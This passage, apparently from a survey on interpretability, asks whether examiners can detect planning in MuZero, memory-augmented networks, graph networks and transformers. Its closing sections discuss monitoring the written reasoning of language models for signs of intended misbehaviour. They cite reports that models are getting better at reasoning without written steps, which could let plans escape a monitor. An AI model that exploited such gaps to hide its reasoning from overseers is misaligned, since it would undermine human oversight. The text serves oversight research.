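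In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Guei and colleagues decoded a search tree and found branches in which a player put a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after the game was over. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, but the estimated value still favoured Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game. The decoded boards for impossible positions were blurry, though some of the blur may come from the decoder, which was trained on real games.

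The hidden states also became less accurate with depth, more so in the Atari games than in the board games. MuZero can tolerate these errors because its search averages the values of many states. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in two Atari games, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, fell once the search simulated thousands of steps.

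An examiner who didn't know MuZero's design could easily misread its search tree. A probe for the real board would be less accurate at greater depth, so the examiner might conclude that the search stops there when it actually continues. A decoded branch with an illegal move would look like a plan to cheat, when in fact the learned model just handles that part of the tree badly.

The tree also doesn't account for the whole decision. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero on two simple control tasks and on Breakout. The learned model became less accurate as behaviour moved further from the behaviour that produced its training data, which limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours moves to which the policy network, which suggests moves, gives high probability, and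 the model tends to be more accurate for those moves.

In the Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chooses the move. They suggest that this network had learned the benefits of search during training. On the tasks that He, Moerland and colleagues studied, the full search did substantially better than the policy network alone, so the importance of the visible search depends on the task. Where it matters little, the choice of move depends mostly on an ordinary network, which may or may not plan.

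### Planning outside the memory

The same thing can happen in a memory-augmented network, since its controller also has a hidden state. An examiner can't rule out a hidden plan just because the controller is small. For example, the controller that learned binary addition in Papazov and colleagues' experiments stores 11 numbers of 32 bits each, or 352 bits in total. A move in one of four directions takes 2 bits, so this hidden state could in principle hold a plan of 176 moves, although addition doesn't require one.

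The discrete graph networks come closest to ruling out undetected planning. They carry only two things from one step to the next, states from a finite list and numbers handled by ordinary program code, and an examiner can check every transition. In the recursive programs of Cai and colleagues, the controller starts each call with an empty hidden state, so it can't use that state to carry a plan into the call.

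An examiner could test whether a standard DNC's controller carries the plan by replacing its hidden state, just before the answer phase, with the hidden state from another run and leaving the memory matrix unchanged. The graphs in the two runs would need the same start and goal but different shortest routes, with edges that arrive in the same order. If the route changes to the other graph's, the controller was carrying the plan. If it still matches the graph in memory, the plan was in memory or the network works it out from there as it answers.

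### Four kinds of network side by side

| | Memory-augmented networks | Discrete graph networks | Recurrent agents (DRC) | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State readable | Yes, if reads are sharp and cells hold one item each | Yes, completely | Mostly, with probes or from labelled channels | Partly, with probes or learned features |
| Mechanism found | Partly for DNCs; fully for some extracted controllers | Yes, for every update | Largely | In small networks; partly in Leela |
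| Correctness proved | Some recursive and extracted programs; no DNC | Updates yes, stopping no | No | No |
| Planning detectable without prior knowledge | Not shown | Not shown | Partly; researchers had to guess the plan's form | Partly, on small graph tasks |
| Largest system shown | DNC with 1,000 memory rows | Graphs with 1,600 nodes | 1.29 million parameters | 70 billion parameters, with probes only |

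The figure for the DRC comes from Filan's interview. The studies use different units, so the entries in the last row give only a rough idea of scale. Still, the networks with correctness proofs are all tiny by current standards, and most of the evidence on large networks comes from probes and a few interventions.

No entry in the detection row is an unqualified "yes". The method that found path merging in small transformers comes fairly close because it didn't assume a particular algorithm. However, the researchers knew the task was to find paths. NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring many things at once instead of testing one guess at a time, which might help when nobody knows what form a plan would take.

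The table also can't show how much of the difference is due to architecture, because the tasks differed too. The memory-augmented and graph networks mostly ran textbook algorithms, the DRC played Sokoban, and the largest transformers wrote poetry. Chung and colleagues held the task constant, but their comparison has no DNC, graph network or transformer agent. A much more informative experiment would train all four kinds of network on the same mazes, without hints, and have examiners look for plans without knowing which networks needed them.

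### Explicit memory in large models

Attaching a graph network to a large model is one way to give it a readable memory. TransNAR, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, joins a transformer to a graph network that has learned classical algorithms. The transformer takes the problem as text, and some of its attention layers can also access the graph network's node states. If the graph network were discrete, an examiner could even verify that part of the system.

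However, the transformer might solve the problem without using the node states, just as a controller can bypass its memory. Swapping the node states for those of another graph would test this. A more basic limitation is that someone has to supply the problem as a graph as well as text. That is easy for a route across a map, but nobody knows what graph to supply when a user asks a model to negotiate a contract.

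Other designs give a language model extra memory vectors, or let it feed a vector of activations back to itself in place of a written word (called latent reasoning). The examiner then knows where each vector is but not what it means. Its meaning may not even matter, as with the extra slots in the image models of *Beyond Visual Memory*.

The most widely used readable memory is the reasoning that many language models write out as text before they answer. Gizmodo describes this as a form of working memory. It resembles the tape of a Turing machine, except that the symbols are words people can read without a decoder. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* treats models that can plan by writing to a scratchpad or database as more worrying than models that only reason step by step, but an examiner can at least read their notes.

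*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers monitor written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. As with a DNC's memory matrix, nothing forces the computation to go through the written reasoning. An examiner can test for a bypass in much the same way, by editing or removing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

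The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are getting better at working without this memory. AISI measured how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests could solve would take such a student about 6 minutes.

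The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which developers are already trying to achieve. Some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without written steps.

The minutes measure how hard the problems are for people, and don't show that the model searched or planned. But they affect what an examiner can conclude from a transcript that shows no sign of planning. If a model can only do six-minute problems without writing, a plan that would take a person an hour to work out would probably leave traces in the text. A model that can do more without writing could form a more elaborate plan without leaving traces.
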